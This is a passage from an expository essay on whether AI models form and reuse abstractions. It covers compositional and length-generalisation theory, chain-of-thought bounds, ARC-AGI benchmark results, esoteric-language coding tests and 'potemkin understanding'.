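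To benefit from the theorem, a model must also have the right form outside its training data. Brady and colleagues prove that this is easier to arrange in a decoder, which turns slots into pictures, than in an encoder, which turns pictures into slots. If the slots do not interact, the right form for a decoder is just

∂²f / ∂z_k ∂z_l = 0 for any two different slots k and l

Changing the animal has the same effect on the picture whatever the place is. A developer can build this property into a decoder or penalise departures from it. The corresponding condition for an encoder depends on the geometry of the set of possible pictures, including those the learner has never seen, so a developer cannot impose it directly.

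The experiments used computer-generated scenes with 32 kinds of animal and 10 backgrounds. Encoders trained from scratch with labels got at least 99.8% of familiar combinations right, but almost none of the new combinations of animal and background. They got 96% to 98% of new pairs of animals right, but the animals in those pictures never overlapped, so the parts did not interact. Encoders first trained on huge collections of other images did much better with new backgrounds, which suggests that a lot of data can make up for the missing preference.

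Brady and colleagues also tried two ways of using a decoder to reduce the data needed. In "replay", a method from a 2024 paper by Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues, the decoder draws new combinations of familiar slots, such as a penguin in a desert, and the encoder trains on these pictures. In search, the computer starts from the encoder's output and adjusts the slots until the decoder reproduces the picture. Replay considerably improved recognition of new combinations of animal and background, and search improved it further, without additional real pictures.

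The theory gives a guarantee, but it assumes the learner has already identified the right slots on its training data. The scenes were also far simpler than most photographs. An everyday concept such as "inside" describes a relation between things, and such relations may not fit the formula.

### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

Slots do not help with longer sums, because these have more parts than any sum in training. In the best-known proposal for transformers, published in 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues at Apple conjectured that a transformer tends to extend a task to longer inputs if a short program in RASP-L solves the task at every length. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can easily do, such as finding an earlier symbol that matches the current one.

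Transformers can extend counting to longer sequences than they were trained on, but they struggle to do the same with addition in the usual notation. The model writes the answer from left to right, while carries run from right to left, and it also has to work out which digits to pair. Zhou and colleagues found that transformers could extend addition to longer numbers if the answer's digits came in reverse order and extra markers showed the pairs. The same transformer design can therefore succeed or fail at the same arithmetic, depending on the notation.

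Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a related result in 2024 about an idealised learner that picks the simplest transformer, by a particular measure, that fits all short inputs. For a precisely defined class of tasks, this learner gets longer inputs right once the training inputs are long enough. The proof does not show that gradient descent behaves like this learner, but it explains success on longer inputs by an inductive bias towards simple programs and predicts which tasks will be difficult.

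### Why written steps help

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a language model writes before its answer. It resembles the pencil and paper in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. By writing steps and reading them back, a model gains working memory without changing its parameters, at least until the text becomes too long for the model to process.

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, analysed when this leads to generalisation. In their setting, the model learns from examples of single steps and must then complete a task of T steps that it has never seen as a whole. For example, it might learn to translate from English to French and from French to German, and then have to translate from English to German. It uses the same learned function at every step. Write R_i for the expected loss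 on step i, k for the number of tokens in a step, and B for the largest possible loss on a token. The expected loss on the final answer is then at most

(B · k / ln 2) · (R₁ + … + R_T)

If every step before the last is right, the model writes the final answer from correct notes, so only R_T matters. Otherwise, the model makes a first mistake at some step, and until then it has read only correct notes of a kind it knows from training. In a wrong step, the model gave at least one correct token a probability of one half or less, so the loss on that token is at least ln 2, and the average loss over the step's k tokens is at least (ln 2)/k. The probability of a mistake at step i is therefore at most R_i · k / ln 2, and summing over all steps gives the bound.

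The sum usually depends on the number of steps, although the factor in front of it does not. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, ten steps could produce a wrong answer up to 10% of the time. Liang and colleagues show that in some tasks the total does grow in proportion to the number of steps.

Estimating these expected losses from a finite sample adds a separate statistical error. With n examples for each step, analysing the T steps one at a time would give an error that grows like T/√n. But the examples for all the steps train the same function, so Liang and colleagues can pool them, and the error grows only like √(T/n). For 100 steps and 10,000 examples per step, ignoring constants, the error is 0.1 instead of 1.

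They tested the theory on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with a task that applies operations such as "reverse" and "rotate" to a string of symbols. After training on three-step problems with written steps, the model solved 99.3% of new three-step problems and 79.3% of nine-step ones. Without written steps, it solved 75.9% and 5.1%. In a further test, similar to SCAN's "jump" test, the model saw "reverse" only in one-step problems, while its longer training problems used the other operations. With written steps, it still solved 87.1% of nine-step problems. The old failure had largely disappeared in this setting, though a direct comparison with the networks of 2017 would be unfair because the model had already trained on a great deal of text.

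One result fits the theory less well. After training on single steps alone, the model solved 91.8% of three-step problems but only 22.3% of nine-step problems. If mistakes were independent and equally likely at every step, it should have solved about 77% of the nine-step problems. The steps had probably become unfamiliar, because a nine-step problem begins with a much longer list of operations than the model saw in training. The main theorem assumes that each step looks like the training data. Liang and colleagues have a version for steps that do not, but it adds a penalty for every difference between the distribution of those steps and the training distribution.

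The notes must also contain everything the next step requires. When Liang and colleagues removed the list of remaining operations and the current string from the notes, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. Their theory covers only training in which the correct steps are visible, which excludes reinforcement learning.

### Building up from shorter problems

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, June 2026) studies a simplified form of that kind of training. A machine reads one symbol at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule that the learner doesn't know. The learner has to predict the state after T symbols. For example, the state could be the hour on a clock face, and each symbol the number of hours to add. Any stretch of a long problem is itself a shorter problem, so a model that can solve short problems can solve a long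 one by working through it stretch by stretch.

Mistakes on the pieces of a divided problem add up. If a long problem is divided into L pieces, keeping the error rate on each piece below 1/(4L) is enough to keep the overall error rate to at most a quarter. Training directly on single steps to reach that accuracy would cancel the benefit of dividing the problem. Rajaraman and colleagues instead use boosting, which trains several fairly weak models in turn, each with more emphasis on the earlier ones' mistakes, and combines their outputs by vote. Their algorithm alternates between boosting models on short pieces and joining the pieces into longer ones.

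In one version, the learner can ask for the correct state at any point it chooses. Asking for every intermediate state would take a number of answers proportional to T, but the algorithm needs a number that grows more slowly than any power of T.

The other version starts with a model that can solve short problems some of the time and a checker that only marks a proposed state right or wrong. If the model has an even chance of getting a ten-symbol block right, its chance of getting all 100 blocks of a 1,000-symbol problem right in one attempt is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, so ordinary trial and error would almost never earn a reward. The algorithm avoids this by learning blocks first, so the number of checks it needs depends on the model's chance of success on a single block, not on the whole problem.

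This supports the idea that a learner with modest competence can become much more competent through training it largely organises for itself. But the checker has to work at every intermediate point, which is a much stronger requirement than grading the final result. The rule must also be deterministic, and the state must summarise everything that matters about the past. In a long proof or a business negotiation, the state may be hard to define.

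### Dividing the work outside the network

Developers can also divide a task with software. In an early example, Denny Zhou and colleagues reported in 2022 that the language model code-davinci-002 solved more than 99% of SCAN's length test when prompted to break each command into shorter ones and handle them in turn. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, it solved 16%. The model may have learned what "jump" and "twice" meant in its earlier training, but that was evidently not enough to solve most of the test.

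Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied how training works with harnesses, the software around a language model. In most harnesses, the model rereads a record of everything it has done, and that record grows until it no longer resembles anything in training. Their preferred harness, the Recursive Language Model, keeps a long document outside the model. The model writes short programs that cut the document into pieces and send each piece to a fresh copy of a language model. Each copy gets a familiar kind of input, even if nobody has trained the system on the whole task.

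In November 2026, they reported training Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model, on short versions of six tasks and testing it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With the recursive harness, performance on the long versions closely followed performance on the short ones. Without a harness, the model often did better on the short versions but improved less on the long ones. Some strategies also transferred between subjects. Training the system to find documents with a similar writing style made it better at finding similar mathematics problems.

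On eight harder benchmarks, however, the same training on short tasks helped much less, raising the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5. The score rose more, to 58.5, after another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, studied material from each benchmark, identified a suitable way to divide the work and built practice tasks around it. The system thus learned to apply divisions that Claude had found.

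A final experiment chained together four tasks that the model could solve individually. The trained model completed 55.2% of these chains. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole system reduced this to 47.2%, but training it on examples of such delegation raised it to 77.5%. The model therefore had to learn how to delegate as well as how to do each task.

### Finding the parts

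These results weaken the second premise, that theory neither explains nor guarantees abstraction, as it applies to reuse. Theory now gives precise conditions under which a learner can apply what it knows to new combinations and much longer problems, and ordinary networks have done so in experiments. The bounds concern average error, so none of this amounts to exact learning. But failure outside the training distribution is no longer a safe default assumption for every kind of novelty.

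The conditions are less restrictive for language models than they may appear, because people have already divided much of the world into words and written out the steps of many calculations and proofs. A model that learns from these texts gets many parts and steps without having to discover them. The conditions are hardest to meet where nobody has written down the steps, where no checker can judge unfinished work, or where the data contain too few overlapping combinations to separate one part from another.

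The theorems explain much less about where good parts come from. Brady and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested new combinations of animals and surface textures. Their model had slots for objects and backgrounds but none for texture, so it never represented an animal separately from its skin. It could place a familiar animal in a new setting, but replay could not give the animal another animal's skin.

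## Learning an unfamiliar task from little experience

In most recombination experiments, the learner practised the parts many times before having to combine them. Chollet is more interested in what a learner can do after very little practice. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and he has since helped build a series of tests based on that idea. On the newest test, the best AI score rose from under 1% to nearly 100% between March and September 2026. This rise matters for the third premise, that current AI systems do not form or use abstractions well enough for general intelligence.

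### Intelligence as efficiency

Since developers can buy skill at a fixed task with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data, Chollet wants a measure of intelligence to take four things into account:

- Scope is the set of tasks on which we compare systems, with a value for each task.
- Priors are the relevant information that a system has before it starts on a task.
- Experience is the relevant new information that it receives while it learns.
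- Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour needed in the final test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have been enough in practice.

In simplified form, the definition is

intelligence = the average, over all tasks in the scope, of value × skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Chollet expresses the last three quantities as description lengths. Let S be the shortest program that does well enough in the final test, and T the shortest program that would have done as well as possible in practice. Write K(S) for the length of S in bits, and K(S | x) for the number of bits it takes to specify S for someone who already has x. Then

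priors = 1 − K(S | the system at the start) / K(S)

generalisation difficulty = K(S | T and the system at the start) / K(S)

Experience is a sum over the steps of practice. Each step adds the share of S that a perfect learner could have worked out from that step's data. If a slow learner misses some information and has to see it again, that information counts again.

Suppose S takes 1,000 bits, and three learners end up equally skilled. The first starts with 100 relevant bits, gets 400 more from practice, and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. Leaving out value and skill, which are the same for all three, it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 1. The second is like the first but has to see everything six times, so it scores 0.5 / (0.1 + 2.4) = 0.2. The third learner's developers built in 900 of the 1,000 bits. At most 100 bits remain to be found, so its generalisation difficulty is at most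 0.1 and its score is at most 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11.

Under this definition, a language model's priors include what it learned from its training text only to the extent that this helps with the task at hand. Training on trillions of words does not count against a model if the words are irrelevant to the new task, so the measure penalizes large models less than people often assume.

The definition also departs from the idea that the shortest rule that fits the data is the best one, because preparing for new cases can take a longer program than summarising past ones. In Chollet's example, a learner sees two labelled points on a line, −0.75 ("no") and 0.15 ("yes"). "Positive numbers are yes" is a very short rule that fits both, but it fails if −0.1 turns out to be "yes". A learner that had stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right.

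No general method can compute the length of the shortest program, so nobody can calculate the formula's value for a real system. Instead, the formula serves as a guide to designing tests. The tasks should be new to the system and its developers, practice should be scarce, and people and machines should start with similar priors. The tests should cover tasks that people can do, because Chollet thinks human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map but surprisingly bad at finding the longest one.

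### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, appeared in 2019. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Here is a miniature puzzle of this kind, with R for a red square, B for a blue one and dots for empty cells:

| Example | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R . . . B | . . . R B |
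| 2 | B . . R . | B R . . . |

In the test grid, a red square is at the top of a column and a blue one is at the bottom. The rule "move red three cells to the right" fits the first example but not the second. "Move red along its row until it touches blue" fits both examples but can't be applied when the squares share a column. "Move red towards blue until they touch" also fits both, and in the test grid it puts the red square just above the blue one. A contrived rule that leaves columns unchanged would fit the examples too, so the test-taker needs an inductive bias as well as the data to choose between these rules.

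Chollet wanted that bias to be one everybody shares, so the puzzles rely only on what some psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from infancy. It includes the ideas that objects persist and can collide, that some things pursue goals, and that one thing can be inside another. Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. The test-taker must draw the whole output grid, and one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

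The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, recounts the history of the test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In 2020 the best entry in a public competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Four years later, entrants reached 53.5%, helped by test-time training, in which a network adjusts its parameters on a puzzle's own examples before answering. Ordinary language models did badly however large they were. In late 2024, OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write long chains of thought before they answer, did better.

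ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 and was meant to isolate deeper reasoning. Its puzzles use the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but require solvers to apply several rules in sequence or interpret symbols whose meaning the examples define. They take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The winning entry in the 2025 competition solved 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in the results of 4 December 2026, four teams passed 85% and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%.

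High scores on these puzzles are weaker evidence than Chollet hoped. The foundation believes that leading models have trained, by accident or by design, on enough similar puzzles that they need much less adaptation to solve these. When the foundation's staff tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, they sent the grids as plain numbers and did not mention the test's name or any colours. The model's reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colour code that ARC puzzles use. In Chollet's terms, such training raises a system's priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty. Other researchers have built variants such as ConceptARC and PotARCin to check whether correct answers come from the intended concept.

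### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small games, of which 110 are private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The foundation wanted to test whether a player can explore, build a model of how the game works, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

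The designers took several precautions against shortcuts. Except in some introductory levels, a player who acts at random must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of passing. The private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. To check that two games were really different, the designers used description length to measure how much they shared. They looked for one program that could play both games, and if it was less than half as long as two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar.

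ARC Prize describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as 100% solvable by people, which means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished it. The results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, add up to only 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%, in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. All ten people who tried the easiest game finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried another did.

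Scores depend on actions, not just on wins. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h actions and the AI needs a, the AI earns

(h / a)²

for that level, with a limited bonus for beating the person. The value of h is the median among people who completed the level. Later levels count for more, and the tester stops an agent that uses five times as many actions as the human median. An agent that finished every level with twice as many actions as people would score only 25%. Thinking is free, since only moves in the game count as actions.

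At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok-4.20 0.10%.

### How the early models failed

A harsh scoring formula does not explain results that low. The next two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize examined 160 recordings of their games and describes three common failures in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

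The most frequent failure was to notice what an action did without working out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the container and which applied the paint, but it never combined the two actions into a plan.

The second failure was applying the wrong abstraction. The models mistook unfamiliar games for Tetris, Frogger, Breakout and other games from their training data, then wasted moves testing rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5, for example, treated a game about combining keys as Breakout.

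The third was to win a level without learning how the game worked. In another game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions despite misinterpreting a click as teleporting its character. The mistake happened not to matter on that level. On the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, the model kept using a version of its false theory and never recovered.

Opus 4.7 tended to settle quickly on a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often generated the right idea but moved on to others without acting on it. Both are failures of abstraction in the sense relevant to the third premise, and they are more informative than the scores.

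Some of the trouble may have been forgetting, however. A model that loses most of its reasoning after each move will have difficulty keeping a theory, even if it is good at forming one. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that GPT-5.6 Sol did far better when the harness kept its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. In the paint game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

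### GPT-6 Astra

The large jump came with GPT-6 Astra, whose results ARC Prize published on 3 September 2026. The foundation tested it in two ways. Its standard harness treats all models alike and carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The other harness uses the developer's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. Newer models have since been tested in the same two ways, and Faisal reports their scores:

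| Model | Results published | Standard harness | Developer's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% | none reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | none reported |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Astra's 99.9% came from a run at the third-highest of its six settings for reasoning effort. At the maximum setting it scored 98.6%, using fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so this comparison is stricter than one with a typical person. Before the launch, the foundation had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. It now says that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently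 as people.

Astra's notes are the best evidence that it formed abstractions. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, it named each mechanism by its colour number and recorded the mechanisms' lengths, the positions of their controls and the order in which to adjust them. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A full description of the screen would list 4,096 cells. The notes are abstract because they leave out nearly all of that detail and keep what the next moves depended on.

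With the standard harness, Astra kept only its notes from earlier moves, so anything it learned about the rules had to be in them for it to use later. This makes it hard to believe that it chose its moves without relying on the notes. The 62.7% score therefore shows fairly directly that Astra could write down a working model of a new game and then play from it.

With access to a programming environment, Astra wrote software for individual games. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This check resembles the test for causal abstraction, in which the small model must give the right result after an intervention on the large one.

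### What the scores leave out

Action counts measure only the experience Astra got within a game, not its training data or the computation it used. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. AI prices fall quickly, so the cost difference is probably temporary, but the difference in prior experience is harder to assess.

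In Chollet's formula, the action count is a rough measure of experience, and the test's design is supposed to control for priors and generalisation difficulty. If OpenAI had trained Astra on a huge number of similar games, this control would have failed. The ARC Prize post reports no sign of that, and the private games differ from the public ones. But the foundation reached its conclusion about the earlier puzzles only from a slip in a model's reasoning, and Astra's reasoning is hidden. The notes would still be some evidence even if Astra had trained on similar games. A system that has learned from many games how to work out the rules of a new one has learned something useful, though the skill may work only for games of this kind.

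The choice of harness can affect scores even more than the choice of model. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features and 35.2% in the standard harness. The standard harness is better for comparing models, but OpenAI's features arguably give a better comparison with people, who do not have to wipe their memory after every move and rely on notes.

A harness can also bring in human knowledge unnoticed. The ARC-AGI-3 paper describes one that researchers at Duke University developed with a few of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game. OpenAI's features are much more general, since they only preserve and condense what the model has produced.

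The games are also much tidier than most real tasks. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. Each has a definite goal, and nothing changes while the player thinks. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks from Epoch's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. This shows that learning small games faster than people is not enough for general capability. It doesn't show that the models lacked abstractions, because work can go wrong for many other reasons.

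The foundation interprets Astra's result similarly. It called the result "a noticeable step-function change" and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI. It had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Chollet reviewed the September post before publication, though the post does not quote him separately. In April, the ARC-AGI-3 paper, which lists him as the benchmark's designer, had said that AI models' reasoning remained tied to their knowledge of a domain, and that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovations were still well out of reach.

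Astra's success in games built to avoid prior knowledge weakens the first of those claims, but not the second. The next test, ARC-AGI-4, is about invention. Faisal says the foundation hopes to launch it in early 2027.

The results nevertheless refute some stronger versions of the third premise, such as the claim that AI systems cannot work out the rules of a new environment for themselves. A sceptic could still make that claim in March 2026, but by September it was false for environments of this kind.

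### Obscure programming languages

A second line of research uses programming languages instead of games. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five that people invented mostly as jokes or challenges. Brainfuck has eight commands, each a single punctuation mark, for moving along a row of memory cells and changing their contents. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid that the computer can move through in four directions. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The other two languages are Unlambda, which is based on combining functions, and Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays.

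All five languages can express any computation that Python can, but developers rarely use them. Sharma and Chopra found 684,596 projects tagged as Python on the code-sharing site GitHub, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare. They wrote 80 ordinary problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing sequence in a list, and asked five models to solve them in each language. A program had to pass six tests to count as a solution.

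In Python and JavaScript, the best models solved every problem. In the obscure languages, their scores ranged from 0% to 11.2%, even though the prompts included documentation for the language. The models solved only problems from the easiest of the four groups, and none solved anything in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average. The best result, by GPT-5.4 in Befunge-98, came when the model could see its program's output and revise the program up to five times.

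The kind of error depended on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the models usually wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing, for example because they lost track of a memory cell. In the rarer languages, most programs were not valid. The paper interprets this as a sign that the models' knowledge of programming did not carry over to languages that were scarce in their training data.

That was in March 2026. By June, the picture had changed completely for the strongest models. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5, took part in both studies. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma, Thorat and Chopra gave six models a workspace in which they could save files and run programs as often as they liked. They left out Unlambda because it ran too slowly. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order and had three attempts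 at the hidden tests for each. These are the shares of problems they solved:

| Agent | Average of four languages | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.9% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.3% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 32.5% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.7% | 5.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.3% | 5.0% |

The same six agents scored between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, a popular test of repairing ordinary Python software. Their skill in familiar conditions was therefore a poor predictor of how well they would cope with unfamiliar ones, as we would expect from Chollet's definition.

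When working in two unfamiliar languages, Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code, which nobody had suggested to them. On one early problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. In Python, the agent could name a memory cell, and it could write a routine for decimal arithmetic once and reuse it in later problems.

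Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by forbidding them. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 then solved 27 of 80 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. Agents kept most of the benefit when they could write generators in JavaScript or Rust instead of Python. The researchers enforced the ban by removing the agents' command line, which has other uses, so the loss of generators may not explain the whole drop. Saved files and unlimited test runs evidently helped a great deal even without generators, since GPT-5.4 still solved 36% of the problems, compared with its best Brainfuck score of 6.2% in the earlier study.

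The researchers also tried to pass the strategy on to weaker agents. First they gave these agents written advice, based mainly on what Opus 4.6 had done, to write a generator, build reusable pieces, and test them before submitting. In Brainfuck, Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 problems both with and without the advice, and GPT-5.4 mini went from five to eight. Then the researchers added a small library of working Python code for building generators, with no solutions to the problems. Sonnet then solved 64 problems and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53, but Haiku 4.5 solved only seven.

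It seems that the middling agents could understand the idea but could not build the tools to carry it out. Haiku could not use those tools even when it had them. Similarly, extra test runs helped Opus 4.6 a lot but Haiku hardly at all.

These studies give good evidence that strong models can reuse abstractions in an unfamiliar setting, but less evidence that they can form new ones. The problems were standard exercises, and the agents got a reference card for each language. The agents solved the problems by translating from Python, which they knew very well, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the obscure languages were absent from the training data. But a programmer who had to learn Brainfuck would probably do much the same, so relying on Python is hardly a sign of poor understanding. GPT-5.4 failed in March mostly because it lacked adequate tools, although Kimi K2.5 did badly even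 with them.

### How much experience machines need

Sutskever's claim that models generalise much worse than people is partly about how much experience they need. In the interview with Patel, he compared models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well, and Sutskever expected this second student to have the better career. Evolution may have given people a head start in seeing and moving, but he thought this did not explain well how they learn mathematics or coding, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

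A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13, while Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, several hundred thousand times as many. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the models' inefficiency, because children also learn from what they see and do, and the models learn much that children don't, including law, organic chemistry and a hundred languages. The gap is still very large after generous allowance for both points.

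Some researchers study this problem by training small networks from scratch on very little data. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, from early 2026, describes a small transformer that trained for an hour and a half on a single graphics card. It learned only from the ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden, and solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December a network with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. Networks trained on little data are therefore improving on these puzzles, but they still score well below the largest systems, which receive far more training.

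Good priors can replace some of the data. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes a system with no neural network. Hand-written detectors for core knowledge guide its search for short programs that explain a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 for less than a hundredth of a cent each. This is the trade-off in the denominator of Chollet's formula, where more priors can make up for less experience.

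These results don't compare machines and people on equal terms, because their prior experience differs. An adult attempting an ARC puzzle has decades of experience with objects, which a network trained from scratch lacks. A pre-trained model has a great deal of experience, but of a different kind. Researchers can still compare how much new experience each needs on a new task, and by that measure machines are no longer always less efficient than people. Astra needed about half as many actions as people in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

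Both findings can be true because they concern different stages of learning. Training a model takes far more data than a child needs, but the trained model may then learn some new tasks quickly. Similarly, Lake and Baroni's small network could learn invented words from a few examples only after long practice. The trained model's efficiency matters more for the third premise, which is about what current systems can do. The amount of training data matters more for the second premise, that theory neither explains nor guarantees abstraction, because a method that needs so much data may fail to produce the right abstractions where data are scarce.

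The evidence for quick learning also covers only short periods. The median human attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 game lasted 7.4 minutes. Astra kept what it learned in notes or in hidden reasoning, and playing a game did not change its parameters. A person who starts a new job must keep learning for months, often from rare and ambiguous feedback. We cannot infer from the number of actions in a short game how much experience a model would need to do that.

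## Whether a correct answer shows that the concept was understood

Most of the tests described so far count correct answers, but a system can reach a correct answer by a rule that has nothing to do with the concept. Here is a simple puzzle in the ARC format. Each row of coloured cells turns into a single colour, and the tester gives the colours to a language model as numbers:

| Row | Answer |
|---|---|
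| 3 3 7 3 3 | 7 |
| 1 4 8 | 4 |
| 6 6 5 6 6 | ? |

Most people would answer 5, because in both examples the answer is the middle colour. Another rule also fits the examples and gives 5. It sorts the numbers that occur least often and takes the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. The two rules give different answers for a row such as 9 2 4, where the middle colour is 2 but the sorting rule gives 4.

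*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 answered a puzzle about middle colours correctly but gave a sorting rule, while OpenAI's o3 gave the intended rule. Cognitive scientists would say that the two models had the same performance (their score on the test) but perhaps not the same competence (the general ability the test is supposed to measure).

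### Why exams work for people

People can also answer exam questions correctly without understanding the concept, yet we mostly trust exams. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this trust is reasonable because people misunderstand concepts in only a few typical ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

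In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A keystone is a minimal set S of questions such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must therefore have the right concept, but a language model may not, because its interpretation may lie outside F_h. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the legendary fake villages, for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but has the wrong interpretation. The puzzle above may be a keystone for people, since hardly anybody would think of sorting colour codes, but it clearly isn't one for Claude.

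An exam designed for people is a valid test of a model if the model misunderstands concepts in the same ways as people, or if the exam happens to include questions that reveal the model's own mistakes, as the row 9 2 4 does. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that such exams are valid only in the first case, which is a little too strong.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" measured how often models fail to use a concept they can define. It tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. After a correct definition, they still misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples. (The paper reports this rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error so that guessing counts as 1.) They also failed about 40% of the time when they had to write a new example or edit an existing one. GPT-4o, for instance,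 correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not rhyme, and then recognised that they did not.

In *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objected that students often memorise definitions they cannot apply, and that the study did not test any people. The lack of human participants is a serious gap, especially for the psychological concepts, where the correct answer was a majority vote of three experts on whether a Reddit post showed, for example, "naive cynicism". The critic still doubted that people would fail 20 to 30% of the time, and accepted the results as some evidence that language models generalise badly. The critic's post halves all the failure rates, but Mancoridis and colleagues had doubled only those for classification, so the post understates the others.

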